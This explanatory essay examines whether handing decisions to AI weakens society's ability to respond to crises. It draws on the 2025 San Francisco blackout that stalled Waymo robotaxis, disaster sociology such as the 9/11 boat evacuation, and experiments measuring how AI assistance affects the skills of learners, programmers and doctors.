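# Whether delegating decisions to AI erodes society's capacity to respond to crises

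## What the claim says and how to test it

People and institutions increasingly let AI systems make decisions for them, or follow AI recommendations without working the matter out themselves. Some writers argue that this weakens a society in ways that stay hidden until a crisis. They say that people lose skills they no longer use, their methods become more alike, and few are ready to take over when AI systems fail. Others reply that AI makes societies better at handling disasters, and that people have always handed tasks to tools without harm. The dispute draws on experiments about skill loss, disaster research, and older philosophical arguments about diversity, hardship and effort.

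A blackout in San Francisco is a small example of a decision that people handed over in calm times and needed back in an emergency. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 30% of the city and darkened its traffic lights. The driverless taxi company Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes first send a request to remote staff to confirm the safest choice. The company had set up these checks early on, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time requests spiked, the staff fell behind, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

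The cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But city officials citing Waymo's data counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), which reported on a hearing the following March. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but given the size of the fleet, this is probably also a count of stops. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

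The San Francisco case is poor evidence of lost skill, because people there still knew how to cross a junction. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" in which the company could not help so many cars at once. The case illustrates a different weakness fairly well, a human backup sized for ordinary days. Waymo responded by delegating more to the cars. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights need not contact remote staff. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there again in November 2026, because several cars could not get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams.

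### Delegation, crisis and resilience

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, or following its recommendation without forming a judgment of one's own. How much a person hands over depends on the arrangement. The system may give only advice, fill in a default answer that the person can change, prepare the whole decision for a person to approve, or act with full autonomy, without asking anyone. The formal arrangement may not show how much a person has delegated in practice. A hospital's rules might count it as human approval both when a doctor studies a scan before looking at the AI's reading and when the doctor signs whatever the AI's reading contains, but only the second is delegation.

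*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, recommends matching the degree of human control to the task. Full automation may suit low-risk or very fast tasks. For steady operations, the paper recommends a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in, and for high-consequence decisions, a human "in the loop", who takes part in each one. In strategic or unexpected situations, it recommends that a human be in command. That last recommendation depends on people still being able to take command, which is the point in dispute.

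A crisis is a serious, urgent and partly unforeseen disruption that normal procedures cannot handle, so a large disruption is not always a crisis. *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises* (Howitt, Leonard and Giles, 2017) places emergencies on a spectrum by how novel they are. At the familiar end, which Howitt and Leonard call "Mode R", LoBianco writes that leaders draw on long experience and carry out existing plans, even against very large hazards. In "Mode C" they have to improvise, often alongside agencies they seldom work with. Howitt and Leonard's 2012 slide on Mode C reads, "No one has trained or practiced." The same event can fall at different points on the spectrum for different people. For a San Francisco driver, a dark traffic light was a nuisance with a known rule, but a whole district of dark lights overwhelmed the procedure that Waymo's remote staff were following.

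Resilience is the ability of a society to keep its essential functions through a shock, or to restore or reorganise them afterwards. The term owes much to the ecologist C. S. Holling, whose *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) distinguished two properties that ecologists had both called "stability". Holling used "stability" to mean the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable in this sense if it returns faster and swings less. He used "resilience" to mean the ability to absorb a shock without collapsing into something else. A system can have much of one and little of the other. For example, an electricity grid might recover from common faults within seconds but still fail completely in a rare one.

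Much of the worry about AI is that it could help a society recover faster from familiar disturbances while reducing the size of the unfamiliar shock the society can survive. If so, a society's long record of quick recoveries would not show that it could survive a large unfamiliar shock.

Human fallback is also distinct from crisis capacity. It is what people can still do if the AI system fails or is unavailable, whereas crisis capacity is what a society's people and machines can do together when a crisis comes. A study can therefore show that the fallback has shrunk without showing whether crisis capacity has. A fallback may also exist only in written plans. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with firms that depend on AI, counts human oversight as a safeguard only if the firm staffs it, keeps those people competent to work without the AI, and has them practise often enough. The paper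 calls the fallback "fictional" where the firm has let the manual process deteriorate.

### The argument in five steps

Those who make the claim seldom set it out in full. With its premises written down, it runs as follows:

1. Crises need human capacities that routine does not show.
2. Practice, variety and effort keep these capacities alive.
3. Delegation to AI reduces practice, variety and effort.
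4. AI does not replace what people have lost when the crisis comes.
5. So delegation lowers crisis capacity.

Crisis researchers broadly support premise 1. Howitt, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *CPL Program on Crisis Leadership*, says that emergency organisations have to be "ambidextrous", meaning disciplined in the routine emergencies that make up most of their work and quick to adapt when standard practice fails. If routine work does not show whether an organisation has a capacity, ordinary performance figures cannot show when it loses that capacity. A firm's output could rise every year while its ability to cope without AI declined. A sceptic may fairly object that this makes the claim hard to refute. The evidence has to come from real emergencies or from trials in which someone deliberately takes the AI away.

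Premise 2 is harder to defend than it looks. If nobody has practised for a true crisis, everyday practice helps only to the extent that it carries over to improvised tasks. A nurse who calculates doses by hand every day will keep that skill, but she may not cope any better when the ward floods.

Premise 3 contains three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, concerns only practice. Someone who lets AI write routine letters may get worse at writing them but spend the time saved on more varied and demanding work.

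The argument depends mostly on premise 4. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* gives it some support, since AI may fail when events go beyond the assumptions built into it. But the paper also points out that stress, information overload and bias degrade human judgment in a crisis, so the people AI displaced would also have performed below their best. Even if AI fails to replace a lost skill, it might contribute something worth more, such as an earlier flood warning. For the conclusion to follow, premise 4 has to be a claim about amounts, namely that AI's contribution is smaller than the loss.

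### A test for the claim

A simple formula makes the comparison explicit. After delegation, the expected quality of a society's response to a crisis is

pA + (1 − p)H

where p is the chance that the AI works, given that a crisis has come, A is how good the response is when it does, and H is the human fallback. The figure to beat is U, the quality of response from people who never delegated. As long as A is larger than H, delegation helps when p is greater than (U − H) / (A − H).

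Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose unaided people score 70 out of 100, the response with working AI scores 90, and the fallback after years of delegation scores 40. The expected response is then 90p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 50p, which exceeds 70 only if p exceeds 0.6. With p at 0.8 the society averages 80 and has gained ten points. With p at 0.5 it averages 65 and would have done better without the AI. The threshold moves with the other numbers:

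| Unaided people (U) | Working AI (A) | Fallback (H) | Delegation helps if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| 70 | 90 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 90 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 90 | 20 | 0.71 |
| 70 | 100 | 40 | 0.50 |

If people keep all their skills, as in the top row, any working AI is a gain. Making the AI perfect only moves the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5. In this example, maintaining human skills even moderately well helps more than perfecting the AI.

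The chance p is the chance that the system works in a given crisis, not its everyday reliability. A crisis can cut off the power and networks that AI runs on, and it puts the system in conditions its makers did not foresee. The San Francisco blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo's fix afterwards raised p for blackouts but not for floods.

Researchers have begun to work out how to measure H. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes to judge people by whether they preserve or restore a particular function when the AI's reliability changes in a specified way. In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) suggest that workplaces occasionally give less experienced staff tasks without AI, to find out whether the tool is speeding up their learning or masking a loss of skill. Methods like these can give a value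 for H in a radiology department or a control room. For a whole society, H will still have to be inferred, because nobody can switch off all of its AI as a test.

The formula leaves out at least three things. The first is that an average can hide catastrophic results. With p at 0.8, the delegating society averages 80, compared with 70 for the society that never delegated, but it scores 40 in one crisis out of five. Suppose that hospitals close and the water stops when a society scores below 50. Those crises would then push the delegating society below the threshold, while the other society would always stay above it. Holling's kind of resilience concerns whether a society stays above such a threshold.

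The formula covers only two states, AI working and AI absent, so it leaves out cases where people and AI work together. A person who catches the AI's mistakes may do better with it than either would alone. But if the AI is wrong and nobody notices, the response could fall below H, because people who know the system is down at least start thinking for themselves. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and others in which physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Inaccurate advice made their diagnoses worse, whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

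Finally, individual losses need not add up to a social one. A country needs only some engineers who can restart a power grid by hand. Likewise, if most drivers forget how to read a map but rescue crews do not, the crews' ability to fall back on maps hardly changes. But Nicholas Diakopoulos (2026), who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, argues that the benefits people feel as individuals mask wider harms, such as the erosion of trust. Tests of one person at a time would miss those harms.

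### Who holds which view

Diakopoulos wrote for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), the largest recent collection of opinion on the subject, published by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 responded. Of these, 56% expected more advanced AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Asked how resilient people would be to that change, 45% said "a little" or "not at all", while about half expected people to be somewhat or very resilient.

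Anderson and Rainie call the exercise non-scientific because the sample was not random. The essay question also assumed that AI would bring great change and asked what new vulnerabilities might arise, which invites worry. The 45% figure concerns how well people will cope with the spread of AI, not how well a society that relies on AI would cope with a war or an epidemic. The reasoning in the essays is more useful than the percentages. Diakopoulos makes the claim directly, writing that AI in core decision-making can "fundamentally undermine societal resilience". The futurist Roger Spitz warns that delegating decisions can deskill people and adds that "Reliance may slip easily into dependence" (Spitz, 2026). Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst writing in the same collection, expects people to meet the challenge as they have before.

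Writers on AI risk call the feared outcome "enfeeblement". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define it as the gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI. In their account, each decision to delegate is sensible on its own but makes acting without AI a little harder, and the combined effect may become practically impossible to reverse. They support this proposed mechanism mostly by analogy, for instance with the effect of satellite navigation on the sense of direction.

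The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes neither side. It states that AI can strengthen societal resilience by making disaster forecasting, monitoring and response faster and more accurate, and that it might support government functions when human capacity is overwhelmed. In the formula, those are reasons to expect a high A. The same chapter lists keeping humans in the loop as a way to maintain critical functions when AI systems fail, which is a reason to preserve H. It also notes that there is little concrete evidence on how well any of its proposed measures work for AI.

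## What people contribute when a crisis comes

Sociologists have gathered evidence for decades on premise 1, that crises need human capacities that routine does not show. The Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, began field studies in 1963 and had done more than 535 by the time the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli summarised the research in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993). He concluded that people caught in disasters cope fairly well, and that most of the trouble arises in the organisations trying to help them.

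### How people behave

Quarantelli found panic extremely rare in disasters that strike a whole community. In this research, "panic" means wild flight, aimless running or hysterical collapse, not the fear that almost everyone feels. It occurs only when people face a sudden, direct threat to life in a confined space, believe they can still escape, and expect no help from others. A nightclub fire may meet those conditions, but community disasters usually do not.

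Even in confined spaces, most people don't panic. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) describes Johnson's studies of a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a stampede at a rock concert that killed 11. In both, cooperation was more common than selfishness. News reports of panic are unreliable. When a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictitious programme about a nuclear accident, other media reported mass panic within an hour. A survey by Rosengren and colleagues later found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the story at all, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

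Most people in a disaster start helping others. Quarantelli wrote in 1993 that survivors typically carry out more than 90% of rescues, and that they begin before the impact is over. Crime usually falls, although Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths* notes that domestic violence rises. Neighbours cannot do some jobs, such as performing surgery or restoring power.

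Quarantelli observes that people consciously weigh few of their choices in daily life but become very aware of their options in a disaster. This bears on delegation because, if he is right, people do not need a daily habit of deliberation to start deliberating when lives are at stake. How well they then choose depends partly on what they know.

### Why new groups form

Dynes and Quarantelli (1976), in *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises*, sorted responding organisations into four kinds, according to whether each was doing its regular tasks and whether its structure had existed before the emergency.

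| | Regular tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Old structure** | Established: city police direct traffic around an area hit by a tornado | Extending: a construction company digs through debris during a rescue |
| **New structure** | Expanding: Red Cross volunteers run a shelter after a hurricane | Emergent: local officials and an army engineer form a group to coordinate the response to a flood |

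Of the four kinds of organisation, only the established kind works in a crisis much as it does on ordinary days. An expanding organisation often exists mainly on paper until volunteers join it. An extending organisation keeps its people and chain of command but takes on unfamiliar work. An emergent group must create its own structure and tasks. A large bureaucracy may contain all four kinds.

New groups tend to form when existing organisations do not decide fast enough. Dynes and Quarantelli explain this by distinguishing two ways of coordinating work. People can coordinate by plan, following a schedule set in advance, as long as events match it. When events do not, people have to coordinate by feedback, passing on new information and adjusting as they go. Staff at lower levels then make more of the decisions, and the people doing the work communicate more with each other. Somebody also has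 to take on jobs that nobody is responsible for in normal times, such as listing the missing or dealing with large numbers of dead.

New groups form in only some crises. *Group Emergence in Community Crises* (1969) compared three community emergencies that produced them with two that did not, and proposed that psychological, cultural and structural conditions all affect whether groups form. Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most.

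A 1970 fire in southern California shows how ordinary the work of an emergent group can be. Kendra and Wachtendorf describe it in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, drawing on earlier research by Forrest. The authorities could not keep up with registering evacuees and asked local people for help. An officer of a women's club and her husband volunteered, and their group was soon running a stockroom and a first-aid department, feeding the firefighters and washing their clothes. Everyone involved already knew how to do tasks like answering a phone or stacking boxes, and only the way they combined these tasks was new.

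### The boats of 11 September 2001

James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf travelled to New York two days after the attack on the World Trade Center, and later interviewed 100 people who had taken part in the boat evacuation of Lower Manhattan. The authorities had closed the bridges and tunnels, and crowds had gathered along the waterfront.

No single person or agency decided to evacuate people from Manhattan by water on 9/11. Ferries that had been bringing commuters in began taking people out soon after the first plane hit. "There was no one in charge yet," the ferry operator Imperatore recalled in Professional Mariner's *A shining light in our darkest hour*. Some captains asked the Coast Guard for permission and were told first to stand by and then to move into position, according to UDaily's *Study focuses on 9/11 evacuation of Manhattan by water* (2006). When the Coast Guard called for all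 available boats at 10:45 a.m., boats had already been at work for nearly two hours, as Kieran Mulvaney recounts on History.com. The owner of the tug company Reinauer released its boats, and the port captain, Ken Peterson, asked for volunteers among the tug captains.

Michael Day, a Coast Guard lieutenant, did much of the coordination, which he describes in an interview, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Attack on America* (2002). He went out on a vessel belonging to the harbour pilots, who guide ships into port. There was no plan for evacuating Manhattan, so he took the guidebook for OpSail 2000, a sailing event he had helped with, because it listed evacuation points, helipads and places for ambulances to wait. He and the pilots held the tugs in a waiting area and called them in one or two at a time. A civilian inspector who knew how much the different boats could carry went onto a pier to help with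 loading.

Day thought the response worked because everyone understood the purpose and the people involved already trusted one another. The pilots worked with the tug captains every day, and he had met many of the port's companies during an earlier posting. His lesson was to "build your bridges before you need them".

The responders also broke rules. The Coast Guard let its inspectors decide on the spot whether a boat could exceed its certified passenger limit. Kendra and Wachtendorf point out that the inspectors had to avoid both overloading boats and leaving behind people who could have gone. Day allowed a captain to run a ferry carrying 350 people without the required crew after state troopers agreed to help with the lines.

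Nobody kept an exact count of the passengers. In an excerpt from their book *American Dunkirk* in Power & Motoryacht (2021), Kendra and Wachtendorf cite estimates ranging from the South Street Seaport Museum's 300,000 to the Coast Guard's 500,000, over about ten hours. Powers and Daily (2010), in *Community Behavior and Response to Disaster*, give a range that reaches a million. Mulvaney estimates that the fleet had at least 150 vessels and roughly 800 mariners. Day remembered three deaths, all from heart attacks.

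Some of the people moved could have walked north or, later, across the Brooklyn Bridge, so fewer were saved than moved. Conditions were also favourable, with a clear sky and a harbour full of working boats. The researchers chose the case because the improvisation had impressed them, so it shows what improvisation can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

### Social ties, survival and recovery

Trust between pilots and tug captains is one kind of social tie. Other researchers have asked whether ties between ordinary residents affect who survives a disaster.

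The sociologist Eric Klinenberg's 2002 book *Heat Wave* examines the heat wave that killed more than 700 people in Chicago in July 1995. Klinenberg compared two adjoining districts, North Lawndale and South Lawndale, which had similar proportions of old people who were poor or lived alone, but North Lawndale's death rate was about ten times as high. He argues that South Lawndale's busy shopping streets drew old people out of their homes and into contact with others, while empty lots and fear of crime kept North Lawndale's old people indoors. But the districts may have differed in many other ways, and the gap between their death rates does not prove that the people who died were the isolated ones.

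The political scientist Daniel Aldrich and his co-author Yasuyuki Sawada studied 133 municipalities on the coast of north-eastern Japan that the 2011 tsunami struck, where the share of residents who died ranged from zero to about 10%. The height of the wave mattered a great deal, but death rates were also lower in places with more social capital, meaning ties and trust among residents. Aldrich also found that after Tokyo's 1923 earthquake, social capital was a better predictor than the amount of damage of how fast a neighbourhood regained its population. These are correlations, and close-knit places may have other advantages. But they fit Quarantelli's finding that survivors carry out most rescues, since a neighbour is more likely than a stranger to know who is missing.

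### What the four contributions depend on

People brought at least four things to these crises: skill, improvisation, mutual help, and the authority to impose sacrifices and be obeyed. The argument that delegation erodes these holds only if they depend on everyday decision-making, and some depend on it much more than others.

Of what people contribute in a crisis, skill depends most on regular practice. Peterson had learned his trade over years on tugs, and the harbour pilots serve a 14-year apprenticeship. They had handled boats in that harbour every working day, though they had not trained for this evacuation. If the tugs had been steering themselves for a decade, fewer people could have taken the wheel. But only some of those involved needed such skill. One captain got a large dinner-cruise boat out of its marina with the help of two foreign tourists who had never crewed a vessel. Much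 of the work in a disaster consists of "smaller kinds of activities that anybody can do", Kendra told Delaware Public Media (2016).

Improvisation draws on knowledge too, and Kendra and Wachtendorf argue that planning improves it, because a plan keeps some things steady while others change. Improvisation also depends on permission. Day felt free to break rules because his admiral had made clear he would back people who did the right thing. Quarantelli reports that the more formal and bureaucratic an organisation is before a disaster, the harder it is for it to change how it exchanges information with others during one. An organisation that allows its staff no discretion on ordinary days probably cannot expect much initiative from them in an emergency, whether they normally follow a rule book or an AI system's decisions.

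Of the things people contribute in a crisis, mutual help seems the least likely to be eroded by delegating decisions to AI. Quarantelli found that people behave similarly in disasters across cultures, and expected this to continue. Someone who lets software choose a route or fill in a tax return is not obviously less willing to dig a neighbour out of rubble. But mutual help also requires neighbours to know each other, and delegation could weaken it if it removed the errands and conversations through which they meet. If Klinenberg is right that busy shopping streets help protect residents during heat waves, losing that contact could cost lives.

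Authority is harder to judge. Without asking the owners, Day had private yachts worth millions of dollars towed out of a marina to make room for supply boats. When a man objected that Day had no permit for refuelling, Day cited a legal doctrine he had just made up, and the man walked off. Captains cooperated with him partly because the Coast Guard had licensed them all. But he had no way to enforce the formal order that closed the harbour minutes after the second plane hit. Quarantelli found more generally that authority which is weak in calm times becomes weaker in a disaster. This suggests that officials who seldom make decisions in public would struggle to get people to obey them in an emergency.

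The boat evacuation does not show whether people would accept heavy sacrifices, because the passengers wanted to leave. Dynes and Quarantelli distinguish natural disasters, where people broadly agree on what needs doing, from civil disturbances, where they do not. A crisis that requires a long quarantine or strict rationing might begin as the first kind and turn into the second.

### Failures, plans and buildings

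People also often respond to crises slowly, with bias and poor coordination. *Strength of a City*, a Social Science Research Council essay that otherwise praises New York's response to the 2001 attack, cites Hurricane Andrew in 1992 as an example. The authorities had some warning of the hurricane but could not mobilise effectively when it came.

New York also had delays. Trucks leaving the ruins carried dangerous dust and debris hot enough to set their tarpaulins on fire. Kendra and Wachtendorf describe two city departments quarrelling over how to wash the trucks down. The Department of Health wanted equipment in place immediately, while the Department of Design and Construction wanted time to engineer a heated structure that would still work in December. Both were doing their jobs properly, but nobody had decided in advance which need came first.

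Dynes and Quarantelli also describe how judgment goes wrong under stress. People justify hasty decisions after the fact, and sometimes do what outsiders expect instead of more useful work. Quarantelli adds that key officials tend to work until exhausted, then hand over to successors who lack vital information because nobody wrote it down. Volunteers can make matters worse if regular staff have to stop their own work to organise them. These problems lower U, the unaided human score that delegation has to exceed in the previous section's formula.

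People escaped from the World Trade Center because of planning and time as well as their own behaviour. HealthDay reports the sociologist Lee Clarke's view that almost everyone below the impact floors survived, largely because people stayed calm. The Social Science Research Council essay also credits the planning and training that followed the 1993 bombing of the same buildings. People also needed time to get down the stairs. The South Tower stood for 56 minutes after the plane hit it, and the North Tower for 102.

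Quarantelli found that people generally act sensibly on a credible warning, but they depend on organisations to detect the danger and warn them. He found only a partial correlation between planning for disasters and managing them well. One reason he gives is that poor plans require people to do things very different from their everyday work.

### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 holds better for coordination and authority than for skill. Anyone watching New York harbour on an ordinary day could have seen that the tug captains were skilled, but not whether they would work together without a plan or follow a lieutenant on a borrowed boat. The trust that made this cooperation possible came largely from daily work. A port that automated its tugs for good reasons could lose that trust without any change in its ordinary performance.

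Most of this research predates the wide use of AI. In 1993 Quarantelli expected individuals to keep behaving in disasters as they always had, while organisations became more complex and interdependent, with more that could go wrong. The mariners who evacuated people from Manhattan in 2001 had spent their working lives steering their own boats and dealing with one another directly, so their success does not show how well people would respond after years of leaving such work to AI.

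## Whether people lose skills they hand to AI

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the job of supervising an automated industrial plant. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. An operator who has to take over in abnormal conditions therefore needs more skill than one who works by hand every day, but gets less practice. A captain on a self-steering tug would have the same kind of job. Bainbridge added that the plant operators of her time had mostly learned to run the plants by hand before automation, and that their successors would not have that experience.

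Many programmers now oversee an automated system, much as operators do. Engineers surveyed for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said their work had shifted from writing code to supervising what AI wrote. One described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way".

### Four different effects

People who rely on AI can end up worse at a task in at least four ways. A doctor who once read scans well may lose that skill, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A trainee who has always had AI may never learn to read them. A doctor who still reads scans well may trust the AI too much and approve a wrong reading. Someone who could solve a problem alone may give up on it sooner because working without help now feels slow.

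The difference matters in a crisis. If the AI is down, people can't over-trust it, but a missing skill does the most harm. If the AI keeps running and gives wrong answers, over-trust may be the most dangerous of the four.

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) uses Y for what a person produces with AI, K₀ for what they can do without it at the start, and K₁ for what they can do without it after a period of use. The change in skill is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. For one person, K₁ corresponds to the human fallback H. Y can rise whether ΔK is positive or negative, and the usage records that AI companies collect show only Y.

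Even good experiments usually measure deskilling only indirectly, by comparing people who had AI with people who did not. They estimate the change in skill (ΔK) in the AI group minus the change in the control group. This difference can be negative even when both groups improved, if the AI group improved less. Many results that people report as lost skill are of this kind.

### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

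*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of rising difficulty. About half had an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

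The second trial repeated this with some fixes to the design. The third used reading comprehension practice questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test, with five questions before the assistant was removed and three after. The table gives the average shares of the final, unaided problems that people solved and skipped.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
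|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first trial's gap is probably too large, for a reason Liu and colleagues point out. To remove people who could not do fractions, they dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but such people in the AI group could pass this filter by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members than the control group did.

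In the second trial, everyone first solved three easy problems unaided, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, about 12% and 13%. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The 6-point gap is the better single estimate of the effect on fractions.

The evidence that people gave up sooner is weaker. The difference in skip rates was not statistically significant in the second trial (p = 0.24). It was significant in the reading trial, but there the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder, but they did not test this. The participants were also online workers paid a flat fee, so they lost nothing by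 skipping and had little reason to persist. People whose neighbours are trapped under rubble have a much stronger reason, so these skip rates are weak evidence of how long people would persist in a disaster.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for the control group. They also skipped the most problems. These groups had all done about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

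This comparison doesn't show causation, because people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, well above the control group, which had also worked without AI. They were probably more motivated than average, and some of the people who asked it for answers were probably less motivated.

The AI group most likely missed some practice rather than lost a skill. The control group had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand, including one that came up again in the final three. The AI group had done fewer, and people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. The trials therefore support premise 3, that delegation reduces practice, and show that missing practice measurably lowers performance straight away. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the trials don't show whether this effect grows over months or disappears by the next morning.

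### Learners

A longer experiment in Turkish high schools found a similar pattern. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 mathematics students in three groups. One group practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a tutor version that teachers had helped set up and that gave hints instead of solutions, and a control group had only the usual materials, such as textbooks. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did not do detectably worse than the control group in the exam. The researchers concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

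The tutor group's results also suggest that work done with AI help can overstate a person's skill. These students did more than twice as well as the control group while they had help, but for the exam the researchers reported only that the harm had largely gone.

Other trials have found effects in opposite directions. In Barcaui's trial of 120 students, reviewed by Fan, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In a supervised test of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Across the studies Fan reviews, results tend to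 be better when the person keeps doing the thinking, though no trial has randomised that directly, because researchers can assign people a tool but not how they use it.

### Programmers

Perhaps unsurprisingly, AI that does students' exercises gets in the way of their learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who already had a trade. Working with the AI company Anthropic, they recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, and gave them two tasks in Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

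By Anthropic's figures, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The raw difference in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the control group did not.

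Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
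| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny and self-selected, so the individual scores mean little, but the gap between the top three rows and the bottom three is large. People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the control group and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

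None of these programmers had known Trio before, so the study concerns the failure to acquire skills rather than the loss of them. That failure may be the more serious problem over a generation. Bainbridge's operators could fall back on what they had learned before their work was automated. A programmer who learns each new library through an assistant has no such earlier knowledge of that library to fall back on, however experienced she is in general.

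Shen and Tamkin expected a larger loss with agents, AI systems that edit the code themselves, because the user does not even have to think of a good question. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) by having 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some had an agent, and the others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked.

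Then everyone had to add features without the agent, and the result was less clear. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from code that worked, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that head start. Something similar could happen in an office when AI becomes unavailable. The staff might manage for a while with the good work the AI left behind, then struggle when something in it needs to change.

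Balepur and colleagues also found that novices using the agent wrote code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. With the chatbot, the more knowledgeable students did better on the first task. The accuracy of code written with the agent therefore didn't show who had the expertise, and a manager could not have used it to choose the right person to call in an outage.

### Doctors who went back to working without AI

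Colonoscopy has given researchers a rare chance to look for deskilling in experienced professionals at work. A doctor guides a camera through the colon, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for the procedure. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to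 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes between the two periods may explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, lists the mix of patients, the season and longer trends as possible causes. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill built up over years. If the drop is real, the doctors may have changed how they looked at the screen, perhaps because they had got used to waiting for a box to appear.

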